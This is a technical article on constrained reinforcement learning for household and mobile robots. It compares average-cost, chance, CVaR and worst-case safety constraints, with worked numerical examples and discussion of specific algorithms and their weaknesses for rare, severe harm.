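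Zhang and colleagues also claim that their method reduces "long-tail" risks, citing the distribution of episode cost. The constrained policy had no episodes with a cost above 10, and its maximum was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. These figures probably come from the object-finding task, because the average cost of 8.1 on the combined task makes a maximum of 10 or less very unlikely there.

The result shows that the constraint eliminated the episodes with the most violations, which an average-cost budget does not guarantee. But an episode needs many violations to exceed 10, so one in which the robot touches a lit stove once falls at the safe end of the distribution.

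There are also too few episodes to reveal rare events. The three test sets contain 200, 171 and 172 scenes. A robot that injured someone once in 1,000 episodes on average would have a 58% chance of completing all 543 without injuring anyone.

In the "extreme failure" test, the robot received new goals and unfamiliar instructions, so it almost never succeeded. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, while the constrained policy's was 2.20. The constrained policy tended to explore for a while and then stop. A household robot will often receive requests it cannot carry out, and an unconstrained one may keep bumping into things until time runs out.

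The task is extreme in its difficulty, however. The measure is still average cost, and much of that cost comes from repeated collisions. In one video on Zhang and colleagues' project page, an unconstrained policy drives the robot into a harpoon that points towards it, then turns the robot while it is still touching the harpoon. Each violation there adds 1 to the cost, the same as a bump against a door frame.

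So neither test measures how often the policy causes rare, severe harm. The main comparison in *ShieldVLA*, a cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's, doesn't measure this either, because it is also an average. Zhang and colleagues list constraints on CVaR among their plans for future work.

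## What changes if the constraint limits the probability of harm?

A chance constraint limits the frequency of severe harm directly, by keeping the probability of a specified event at or below δ, whereas an average-cost budget limits it only loosely, through Markov's inequality.

### Steps, episodes and thresholds

Some chance constraints apply to each time step separately. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) presents a planner for robots moving among moving obstacles that caps the probability of overlapping any obstacle at each step. Such a cap can still allow a high probability of collision over a long task, because the risks accumulate. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding at each of 600 steps, and the steps are independent, it collides in about 45% of episodes.

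A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability that anything unsafe happens at any point in the episode. Wachi and colleagues call problems with this constraint "quite challenging" to solve directly, and say that most earlier work relied on approximations, such as the union bound, or on extra assumptions.

The designer can also limit the probability that the episode cost C passes a threshold x:

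$$P(C > x) \le \delta$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this form and calls it a value-at-risk constraint, a term from finance. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the threshold is 0, this constraint is the same as the joint constraint.

### Counting episodes instead of harm

The probability of an event is the average of its indicator cost:

$$P(C > x) = E\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{C > x\}\bigr]$$

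A chance constraint is an expected-cost constraint with a budget of δ, and a designer can still enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier. The only change is that the algorithm counts episodes in which the event occurs instead of units of harm.

The probability is still an average over all tasks, so the designer still needs a separate limit for tasks with a person nearby.

Here is how Policies A and B fare under two limits and three choices of event.

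| Event | Policy A | Policy B | Limit of 1% | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 0 | 0.1% | Both pass | Only A passes |
| Episode cost above 50 | 0 | 0.1% | Both pass | Only A passes |
| Any harm (cost above 0) | 10% | 0.1% | Only B passes | Neither passes |

Both policies satisfy a 1% limit on the probability of serious injury. Policy B exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of ten. Even that limit would allow 100 serious injuries a day in the fleet that runs a million episodes a day.

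In the last row, the designer pools all harm into one event. The 1% limit then rejects the policy that causes harmless knocks and accepts the one that injures people. With a chance constraint, the designer doesn't have to say how many knocks equal an injury, but still has to decide which harms to group together and how often each may happen.

### Harm beyond the threshold

Suppose a third policy kills someone in 1 episode in 1,000, and the designer assigns a death a cost of 10,000. With a threshold of 50, its violation probability is 0.1%, the same as Policy B's, so any chance constraint on that event allows both or neither. Similarly, if the event is "the robot hurts a person", a bruise and a death each count once.

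An average-cost budget would distinguish these policies, because the average cost rises from 0.1 to 10. Switching to a chance constraint therefore gives control over how often harm occurs but loses some information about how severe it is.

One remedy is to set a separate limit for each class of harm. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) allows any number of chance constraints, each with its own cost, threshold and δ. A designer could allow bruises in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes and deaths in at most 1 in a billion. Each limit still does not distinguish between harms within its class, and the strictest limits concern events that almost never appear in training.

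### The gradient of a probability

To train against a chance constraint, the algorithm needs to know how a small change in the policy changes the probability of the event. The probability of any particular episode is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the policy was to choose each action, and how likely the world was to respond as it did. The policy's parameters θ affect only the first kind. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leads to this formula:

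$$\nabla_\theta P(C > x) = E\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{C > x\} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, adds up these directions for the episodes that exceeded the threshold, and moves the policy the opposite way. This makes every action in a harmful episode less likely, including those unrelated to the harm.

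Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula for the gradient of the probability of staying safe, and say they were the first to give an explicit one. Mestres and colleagues extended it to any bounded quantity that depends on the whole episode.

The indicator multiplies everything else in the gradient estimate, and it is nearly always 0 when harm is rare. In a batch of 500 episodes, Policy B has a 61% chance of injuring nobody. If that happens, the estimated gradient is exactly zero, as it would be for a policy that never injures anyone.

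Writing the formula in terms of staying safe doesn't solve this. The indicator is then 1 in almost every episode, so almost every episode contributes. But the sum of the directions averages to zero over all episodes, so the contributions from safe episodes are nearly all noise.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same researchers, offers a partial remedy. The method trains a critic to estimate the probability of staying safe from a given state and action until the end of the episode. Each action's weight is this estimate if the episode has been safe so far, and 0 if not. An episode that becomes unsafe at step 300 therefore still provides information about the earlier steps. The paper proves that the weights vary less than in the original formula, though the proof leaves out the gradient terms that the weights multiply. The critic also learns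 from experience, so it has no basis for predicting an injury if its training experience includes none.

Rarity also affects the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on safety. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, each safe episode lowers the multiplier by δ times a fixed step size, and each unsafe episode raises it by 1 − δ times that step size. If δ is 1 in 1,000, one unsafe episode raises the multiplier as much as 999 safe ones lower it, so the multiplier drifts down slowly for a long time and then jumps.

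### Why the policy must remember past cost

Suppose a robot crosses a corridor twice, and each fast crossing costs 1. The designer wants the total to exceed 1 in at most 10% of episodes. Consider three ways to behave:

- Going fast and then slow always costs 1, so it never breaks the limit.
- Going slow and then fast also always costs 1.
- Tossing a coin at each crossing costs 2 in 25% of episodes, so it breaks the limit.

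The coin-tossing policy goes fast at each crossing exactly as often as the other two do on average. An unacceptable policy can therefore lie halfway between two acceptable ones, so the set of acceptable policies is not convex. All three policies have an average cost of 1, so an average-cost budget would treat them the same.

As Lu and Yi explain, this breaks the linear structure of average-cost problems, although large neural networks gain less from that structure anyway.

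The robot could toss its coin safely if it remembered, at the second crossing, whether it had gone fast at the first. A policy that depends only on the current corridor can't do this. Under a chance constraint, the best action often depends on what has already happened, so researchers add a record of it to the state.

Limiting the probability of any unsafe step requires adding only one bit to the state. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a flag that starts at 1 and changes to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set. The algorithm can then assign a cost of 1 to the step where the flag changes, so an ordinary cost critic can handle the constraint. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses extra states in a similar way for tasks with no fixed end.

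For a constraint on total cost, the memory holds the remaining budget b, which starts at the threshold and shrinks with every cost. Lu and Yi show that the current state, the remaining budget and the time are enough to work out the probability q of a violation. In simplified form, with c as the cost of action a in state s:

$$q(s, b, t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q(s',\, b - c,\, t+1)$$

At the end of the episode, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from these values gives the probability at the start of the episode.

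This memory can create a bad incentive. Once the budget has run out, the indicator is 1 and nothing the robot does can raise it, so the constraint no longer gives the policy a reason to be careful. A policy that takes the flag as input can learn to behave recklessly after its first violation. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that after an unsafe start, later actions are irrelevant to the constraint. Ending the training episode at the first violation removes the incentive, because the robot then loses all later reward.

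### How much reward a direct limit saves

A designer could avoid these difficulties by limiting the average number of unsafe steps to δ, but that rules out some acceptable policies. Chen and colleagues show that, for long episodes, the best policy under a direct limit on the probability of harm earns at most about λδ more reward than the best policy under the step-count limit, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the step-count problem.

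At δ = 0 the two problems are identical, because both forbid every unsafe step. For small δ, the difference should be small unless the constraint is so hard to meet that λ becomes very large. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any behaviour.

Lu and Yi measured a similar difference on a simulated electricity network with a battery. They limited the probability that the total overload passed a threshold to 15%. They compared the best policy under that limit with the best policy under an average-cost budget strict enough to guarantee the limit by Markov's inequality. The average-cost budget reduced the return from 4.464 to 4.455, or about 0.2%. This was one small problem with a loose limit, and the reduction could be much larger for a robot whose incidents last for many steps.

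### Canary: a bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid the indicator in their method, Canary, by controlling the mean μ and variance σ² of the episode cost. They rely on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any threshold x above the mean:

$$P(C \ge x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (x - \mu)^2}$$

For Policy B, the mean is 0.1. The average of C² is 0.001 × 100² = 10, so the variance is 10 − 0.1² = 9.99. With a threshold of 50, the bound is 9.99 / (9.99 + 49.9²), or about 0.4%, which is four times the true probability of 0.1%.

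Policy A has the same mean but a variance of only 0.09, so its bound is 0.0036%. Cantelli's inequality therefore distinguishes two policies that an average-cost budget can't. For Policy B, however, Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.2%, because it uses the fact that costs are never negative and Cantelli's does not.

Still, Cantelli's inequality is much safer than assuming that costs are normally distributed. A normal distribution with Policy B's mean and variance would put the probability of a cost above 50 at less than 1 in 10⁵⁵.

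To guarantee that the probability is at most δ, Canary requires that the mean is no higher than the threshold and that

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\Bigr)\,\sigma^2 \le (x - \mu)^2$$

For a threshold of 50 and a probability limit of 1 in 10,000, the standard deviation σ must be at most about 0.5. Policy A passes with σ = 0.3, and Policy B fails with σ = 3.2.

The condition is much harder to meet at stricter limits. At 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, the per-task figure derived from HSE's limit on the public's risk of death, the standard deviation must be below about 0.0026. Policy A would fail, even though its cost never exceeds 1. To pass, it would have to cut its harmless knocks from 1 episode in 10 to about 1 in 150,000. The bound therefore restricts minor costs far more than the designer intended.

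For a critic to estimate the variance during training, it must be written as a sum over steps. Tangri and Calliess do this by keeping a running total y of the cost. Without discounting, a new cost c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc. If each collision has a cost of 1, the first adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, which sum to 9, or 3². Each repeated collision in an episode therefore adds more than the last. The policy has to see the running total, so Canary needs a memory as well.

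Canary then follows CPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Among the updates within that limit that meet both conditions, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. If no update meets both, it first brings the mean below the threshold and then reduces the variance. Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how much an update can violate the constraint, but the proof doesn't account for errors in the estimates.

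Every episode with any cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, even if it did not pass the threshold, which is an advantage over the indicator. Canary met a 2% limit at least as reliably as competing methods in three simulated benchmarks. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that its stability depends on some cost occurring in many episodes (a dense cost signal).

Policy B has no such signal, because its only costs come from injuries. In a batch with no injury, the estimated mean and variance and the Cantelli bound are all 0. Canary would help with a robot that often brushes against people before it hits one hard, if the cost function records the light contacts.

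### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues tried to apply chance constraints to real robots. They trained policies in simulation, then ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. They found that the indicator cost "tends to stall learning", possibly because it is sparse, so they used the smoothed cost instead.

In the smoothed version, an unsafe step costs almost 1. A safe step has a slightly negative cost that rises towards 0 as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, so the cost increases before the robot does anything unsafe. If the average undiscounted total cost per episode is at most 0, the probability of an unsafe episode is at most δ.

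RSGF-RL handles the constraint without a Lagrange multiplier. It first computes the update that PPO would make to increase reward, then checks whether this update satisfies the estimated constraint. If not, it substitutes the closest update that does.

The researchers set δ to 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone, and defined safety as follows:

- While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m high, limit how far it leaned, and keep its centre of pressure within the area its feet supported.
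- While squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 m high.
- While crawling, it had to keep its base and head no higher than 0.2 m.
- The drone had to stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles and from the edge of its arena, while some obstacles moved towards it.

Each episode lasted 10 seconds. The squatting policy trained on about 590 million steps, equivalent to 137 days of continuous simulated motion.

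The main baseline was PPO without the constraint. For squatting, the researchers also compared against CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and PPO with fixed safety penalties of several sizes. They plotted the fraction of episodes with at least one violation over training, averaged over five runs, but did not state the rates as numbers.

In the reported experiments, RSGF-RL had substantially fewer violations than PPO in walking and ended with a similar reward. It stayed within the height limits in squatting and crawling, while PPO did not. In squatting, it was safer than CPO and got more reward, and it was safer than the Lagrangian method with very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied a lot between tasks.

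For the drone, PPO included penalties for approaching and hitting obstacles, but it still achieved higher reward by being less safe. Larger penalties made its training unstable. RSGF-RL kept a low violation rate throughout training. On the real drone, its policy avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

These results support the training method more than the probability guarantee. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the observed safety. Discounting alone removes the guarantee. Over a 500-step humanoid episode, it turns a limit of 0.1 into an upper bound of about 3 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

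The limits were also far looser than would be acceptable for injuries. A δ of 0.1 permits a violation in 1 episode in 10, and the violations were bad postures and narrow margins, not harm to people. The early warning in the smoothed cost is proportional to δ. For the humanoid, the costs of a step at the edge of the safe region and one deep inside it differ by at most 0.0002, while an unsafe step has a cost of almost 1. Lowering δ to 1 in 10,000 would make the warning a thousand times weaker.

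## What changes if the constraint limits the average of the worst episodes?

A chance constraint treats all harm beyond its threshold alike, so a bruise and a death can count the same. A CVaR constraint also takes the size of the harm into account. It ranks a policy's episodes by cost, averages the worst fraction α of them, and keeps that average at or below a limit d:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$$

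At α = 1 the worst group contains every episode, so CVaR is the ordinary average. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the highest cost the policy can incur. Some papers, including *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), instead write α = 0.9 for the worst 10%, so "α = 0.1" can mean the worst 10% in one paper and the worst 90% in another.

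### Two definitions of the tail

Let q(u) be the smallest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. If q(0.9) = 5, at least 90% of episodes cost 5 or less. The quantile q(1 − α) marks the edge of the worst group and has its own name, value-at-risk. CVaR averages the quantiles beyond that edge:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du$$

Tetteh and Fleming estimate the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 10% of episodes by running a trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten most costly. In their example, 90 episodes cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each. The average cost is 10, within their budget of 25, but the CVaR is 100.

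Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all costs at or above the quantile. That works for costs that vary continuously but fails for Policy B, which costs 100 in 1 episode in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. For the worst 10% of episodes, the quantile is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so the simple definition averages all of them and gives 0.1. The worst 10% contains all the injuries and many harmless episodes, and its average is 1.

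A second formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, gives the right answer for any distribution of costs, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) explains:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\bigl[(C-\eta)^+\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here η is a trial threshold, and (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds η, or 0 if it does not. A small increase in η raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(C > η)/α times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes have costs above η, and it reaches its minimum at the value-at-risk.

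For the worst 10% of Policy B's episodes, the best threshold is η = 0, because only 0.1% of episodes have any cost. The formula then gives 0 + 10 × 0.1 = 1. A threshold of 50 gives 50 + 10 × 0.05 = 50.5, which is far above the true average of 1 but still an upper bound on it. Because every threshold gives an upper bound, a policy meets the constraint if the formula gives at most d for some η. A training algorithm can therefore adjust η and the policy together.

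### Why a CVaR limit is also a probability limit

The average of a group is at least as large as its smallest member. If the worst fraction α of episodes averages at most d, the quantile at the edge of that group is at most d too, so no more than a fraction α of episodes can cost more than d:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(C > d) \le \alpha$$

For this reason, Tangri and Calliess call the CVaR constraint a safe approximation of the probability limit. A policy can meet the probability limit and still violate the CVaR constraint. The lethal policy from the chance-constraint comparison, which has a cost of 10,000 in 1 episode in 1,000, and Policy B both meet a 1% limit on the probability of a cost above 50. Over the worst 1% of episodes, the lethal policy's average cost is 1,000 and Policy B's is 10, so a CVaR limit of 50 rejects the lethal policy and accepts Policy B.

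### When harm is rarer than the level

Policies A and B have the same average cost, but their CVaRs differ at stricter levels.

| Worst fraction α | CVaR, Policy A | CVaR, Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

At the worst 10%, a CVaR constraint is no better than an average-cost budget at telling the two apart. If the share of episodes with any cost is at most α, all of them fall into the worst group, and the rest of the group costs nothing. The group's total cost is then the same as the total for all episodes, but the average is over a fraction α of them:

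$$P(C > 0) \le \alpha \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{E[C]}{\alpha}$$

For such a policy, limiting CVaR to d is the same as limiting average cost to αd. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses the same ratio as an upper bound: without estimation error, a limit on average cost guarantees only that CVaR is at most that limit divided by α. Policy B's CVaR equals this bound at all three levels in the table.

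Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" if its worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of at most 25. When harm occurs in fewer than 10% of episodes, this is equivalent to limiting the average cost over all episodes to 2.5. A policy that injured someone in 1 episode in 40, at a cost of 100 each time, would therefore count as tail-safe.

The level therefore has to be as small as the rate of the harm the designer wants to control. For the risk of death that HSE tolerates for the public, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per task, the worst group would contain 1 episode in 370 million.

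A designer could instead keep the limit on average cost and tighten its budget to αd. The two limits differ when a policy also causes common minor harm. With α = 0.1% and d = 5, the tightened budget is 0.005. This rules out Policy A, whose knocks cost 0.1 per episode on average, even though nobody minds them. The CVaR constraint allows Policy A, whose worst episodes cost 1, and rules out Policy B.

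When injuries are the only harm, the CVaR constraint adds nothing to the tighter average-cost budget. If an injury costs 100, limiting the average cost of the worst 0.1% of episodes to 5 allows an injury in at most 1 episode in 20,000, and so does an average-cost budget of 0.005. The result still depends on the cost assigned to an injury. If that cost were 1,000, the same CVaR limit would allow an injury in at most 1 episode in 200,000.

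### Training on whole episodes

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, built a training method on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The current policy runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then adjusts three things:

- It raises the threshold η if more than a fraction α of the episodes reached it, and lowers η if fewer did.
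- It changes the policy to improve the task objective and to make the actions in episodes above η less likely. Each such episode counts in proportion to how far its cost exceeds η, multiplied by λ/α.
- It raises the Lagrange multiplier λ if η plus the average excess divided by α is above the limit d, and lowers λ otherwise.

The threshold adapts fastest and the multiplier slowest, so while each quantity adjusts, the slower ones stay nearly fixed. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy. They tested it on an optimal-stopping problem and on online advertising, neither of which involves a risk of physical injury.

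The policy learns about the constraint only from episodes above the threshold. With batches of 500, that is about 50 episodes per batch for the worst 10%, five for the worst 1%, and one every two batches for the worst 0.1%. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that learning only from the worst outcomes can be very slow. With a CVaR constraint, the reward part of the update still uses every episode, so the slowdown mostly affects safety.

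If harm is rarer than α, the algorithm turns into ordinary average-cost training with a larger weight on cost. Too few episodes reach any positive threshold, so η falls to about 0, and each harmful episode then counts in proportion to its full cost, with a weight of λ/α.

### Why the best action depends on cost already spent

Suppose a robot starts each episode in a crowded kitchen, where it has a 10% chance of causing a cost of 4. It then crosses a hall either quickly, scraping the walls at a cost of 3, or slowly, at no cost. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes must not exceed 4.

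The robot can go quickly whenever the kitchen cost nothing. Its episodes then cost 4 in 10% of cases and 3 in the rest, so the worst 10% average exactly 4. A policy that reacts only to the hall can't do this, because the hall looks the same whatever happened in the kitchen. If it ever goes quickly, some episodes will cost 7 and the worst 10% will average more than 4, so it has to go slowly every time and give up the reward for speed.

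The policy doesn't need the full history, however. Chow and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott that the current state, the time and the accumulated cost are enough. Researchers usually add a remaining budget to the state, as they do for chance constraints, but here it starts at η. In the example η is 4, so after the kitchen the remaining budget is either 4, which leaves room for a cost of 3, or 0. The general reason, given in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), is that the risk measure applies to the whole distribution of outcomes as seen from the start, so later decisions need a record of the episode so far.

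Once an episode's cost exceeds the threshold η, each further unit adds λ/α to the CVaR penalty, whereas a chance constraint adds no penalty for further harm past its threshold. CVaR therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to be careful after a bad start. However, a robot may still incur costs up to η in every episode without penalty.

In Chow and colleagues' version, the whole penalty comes at the end of the episode, so it is hard to tell which action caused it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that because this signal is sparse, developers often have to cap rewards or design a special training curriculum.

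Another approach applies the risk measure at every step, so it doesn't need a record of past cost. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this the dynamic formulation and the whole-episode version the static one in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. The two can give very different results. Suppose each of two steps independently has a 10% chance of costing 1. The worst 10% of whole episodes cost 1.1 on average. The dynamic formulation instead adds the average of the worst 10% of outcomes at each step, which gives 2, a total that occurs in only 1% of episodes. Over hundreds of steps, it would guard against combinations of bad luck that almost never happen.

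### The Gaussian shortcut

Methods for robots usually train a critic to estimate the tail, so that the policy gets a signal at every step. The best-known is Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*. Despite its name, it constrains CVaR and not the worst case. One neural network estimates the mean μ of the cost still to come, and another estimates its variance σ². If the cost follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, CVaR has a simple formula:

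$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mu + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a fraction α of the curve's area to its left. The factor in front of σ is about 1.75 for the worst 10%, 2.67 for the worst 1%, and 3.37 for the worst 0.1%. Yang and colleagues chose this formula because computing CVaR by sampling long episodes takes too much computation.

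Episode costs for rare harm look nothing like a bell curve. With a mean of 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.3 for Policy A and 3.16 for Policy B, the formula gives these results:

| Worst fraction α | Policy A, true | Policy A, Gaussian | Policy B, true | Policy B, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.1 | 100 | 10.7 |

For Policy B, the Gaussian shortcut's estimate of the average cost is more than five times too high for the worst 10% of episodes, which would make training overcautious. For the worst 0.1%, where the constraint should catch the injuries, the estimate is more than nine times too low, so with a limit of 50, training would treat Policy B as safe and lower the multiplier. This underestimate grows as harm gets rarer. If an injury happens once in a million episodes, the estimate for the worst millionth is about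 200 times too low.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, found the same weakness in a toy problem about spies. Each spy goes on up to 100 missions and picks how much risk to take for more information. In one version, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, so total costs form two separate clusters. When the limit applied to the average of the worst 10% of episodes, the Gaussian critic produced a policy whose CVaR exceeded it. Its policies stayed within the limit only at milder levels, from about the worst 70% of episodes up to all of them. When total costs were close to normally distributed, its policies stayed within the limit at every level.

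Tangri and Calliess compared how often simulated robots exceeded the cost limit in an episode with the rate predicted by a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. The normal distribution understated the rate by a factor of about 2 × 10⁶ for a four-legged robot with a battery budget and about 3 × 10⁴ for a robot driving to targets among hazards. The limits were typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. Violations would be almost impossible under a normal distribution, but the robots exceeded the limits in about 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes.

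Other CVaR methods also assume that total cost is normally distributed. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, prove an upper bound on the CVaR of an updated policy that holds only under this assumption, and they test their method on real robots.

### Quantile critics

A quantile critic doesn't assume a particular shape for the cost distribution. In Yang and colleagues' 2022 version, the network takes a state, an action and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and estimates the τ-quantile of future cost. Its training error weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.99, an underestimate counts 99 times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so training moves the estimate to a value that about 99% of outcomes fall below. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm averages the network's estimates for random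 values of τ between 1 − α and 1. In the spy problem, this critic kept the CVaR within the limit at every risk level, although its policies became more pessimistic at strict levels.

Many quantile critics use a fixed set of fractions, and a coarse set can miss rare harm completely. Tetteh and Fleming used 32 quantiles in one of their tests. If 32 quantiles sit at the midpoints of equal intervals, the highest is at about 98.4%. Policy B has zero cost in 99.9% of episodes, so the correct value for all 32 is 0. At the start of an episode, such a critic's CVaR estimate would be about 0 however severe the injury was. Its cost estimate could still be high in a state where injury is likely, such as when the robot is already moving fast towards someone.

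Even with finer quantiles, a critic is least reliable in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR for the worst fraction α of episodes is at most the critic's root-mean-square error over all quantiles, divided by √α. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% makes this bound ten times looser.

Overestimating cost can also cause problems. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with a short path that is occasionally very costly and a long path that is always acceptable. An agent trained with WCSAC took neither path, which the paper attributes to an overestimate of the long path's cost.

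### What the critic estimates and what matters

The people around a robot are exposed to the total cost of each episode, but a critic usually estimates the discounted future cost from a given state and action. Tetteh and Fleming call such quantities "related but not interchangeable".

He and colleagues constrain the undiscounted episode cost but train their critic with a discount factor of 0.99, and they describe the effect of this mismatch as mild. In a 300-step episode, the longest they use, the critic's estimate at the first step gives a violation at the last step only 5% of its full weight. The critic gives the violation nearly full weight once the robot is close to it, so the policy can still learn to avoid the last few bad moves, but it gets a much weaker signal about choices made early in the episode.

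A second gap comes from averaging over states. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if the CVaR of the cost to come is within the limit at every step, but their algorithm updates the multiplier using an average over states from past experience. That average can hide rare situations. In the earlier example, a person is nearby in 1% of tasks, and the robot injures them in 10% of those, at a cost of 100. At the worst 0.1%, the critic's correct estimate of the CVaR is 100 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. These estimates average 1 over the starting states, while the CVaR over all episodes is 100. The average is lower because each estimate covers only the randomness that remains once the situation is known, and the chance of getting a dangerous task acts only as a weight in the average.

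One remedy is to update the multiplier with the costs of complete episodes. Keswani et al. calculate the CVaR from a list of recent episode costs and use the critic only to guide individual actions. He et al. also use complete episodes, but they update the multiplier with the threshold η plus the average cost, without dividing the average by α. If harm occurs in less than a fraction α of episodes, η falls to about 0 and the multiplier enforces only an average-cost budget of d, which is 1/α times the average cost the CVaR constraint would allow.

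A list of recent episodes also has to be long enough to contain the harm. Tetteh and Fleming tested a multiplier that used the ten most recent episodes, so the CVaR of the worst 10% was the cost of the worst episode. For Policy B, any ten episodes have a 99% chance of including no injury. When they include none, the measured CVaR is 0 and the multiplier falls.

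## Can a constraint rule the harm out altogether?

A policy can meet a limit on its average cost, its probability of harm or its CVaR and still hurt somebody. A worst-case constraint limits the cost of every possible episode. Policy A's worst episode costs 1 and Policy B's costs 100, so Policy A meets any limit of at least 1 and below 100, and Policy B breaks it. Policy B would still break the limit if it injured someone only once in a billion episodes. As with a chance constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how many knocks equal an injury, since any injury cost above the limit has the same effect.

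Whether a robot can meet such a limit depends on what "worst" ranges over.

### Every episode, every step or every plausible world

Researchers use three versions of the constraint:

- An almost-sure constraint requires the episode cost to stay within the budget with probability 1, or P(C ≤ d) = 1. It covers every episode that chance could produce.
- A state-wise constraint limits the cost of every single step.
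- A robust constraint must hold in every version of the world that the designer considers plausible, for example at every floor friction within a stated range.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a state-wise constraint with a robot holding a glass. The robot may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Whether it may let go depends only on the present state, not on an average or on earlier events. The limit can also change during an episode, as a speed limit does during a drive.

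The almost-sure version reduces to a state-wise one. Wachi and colleagues prove that the total cost stays within the budget if and only if no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point.

The robust version uses an "uncertainty set", which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. In *Fuz-RL* (2026), the set contains a nominal model and every model within a chosen distance of it. The limit usually still applies to the average cost, but under the least favourable model in the set.

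Suppose Policy A causes 100 knocks in 1,000 test episodes and Policy B causes one injury in 1,000. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 12% for knocks and about 4.7 in 1,000 for injuries. At these upper limits, the average cost is 0.12 for Policy A and 0.47 for Policy B, so a robust budget of 0.2 accepts only Policy A. Policy B fails because a single injury leaves the true injury rate so uncertain.

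Wide sets of possible models make robots too cautious. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" because it treats the environment as an adversary. Less conservative methods average over a fraction α of the models, much like CVaR applied to models instead of episodes.

### Training on the worst step

Limiting the cost of each step separately creates hundreds of constraints per episode. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), or SCPO, replaces them with one limit on the largest step cost in the episode. Ordinary critics estimate sums, not maxima, so the method adds the largest cost so far to the state and counts only increases in it. If four steps cost 0, 2, 1 and 5, the increases are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which sum to the maximum of 5.

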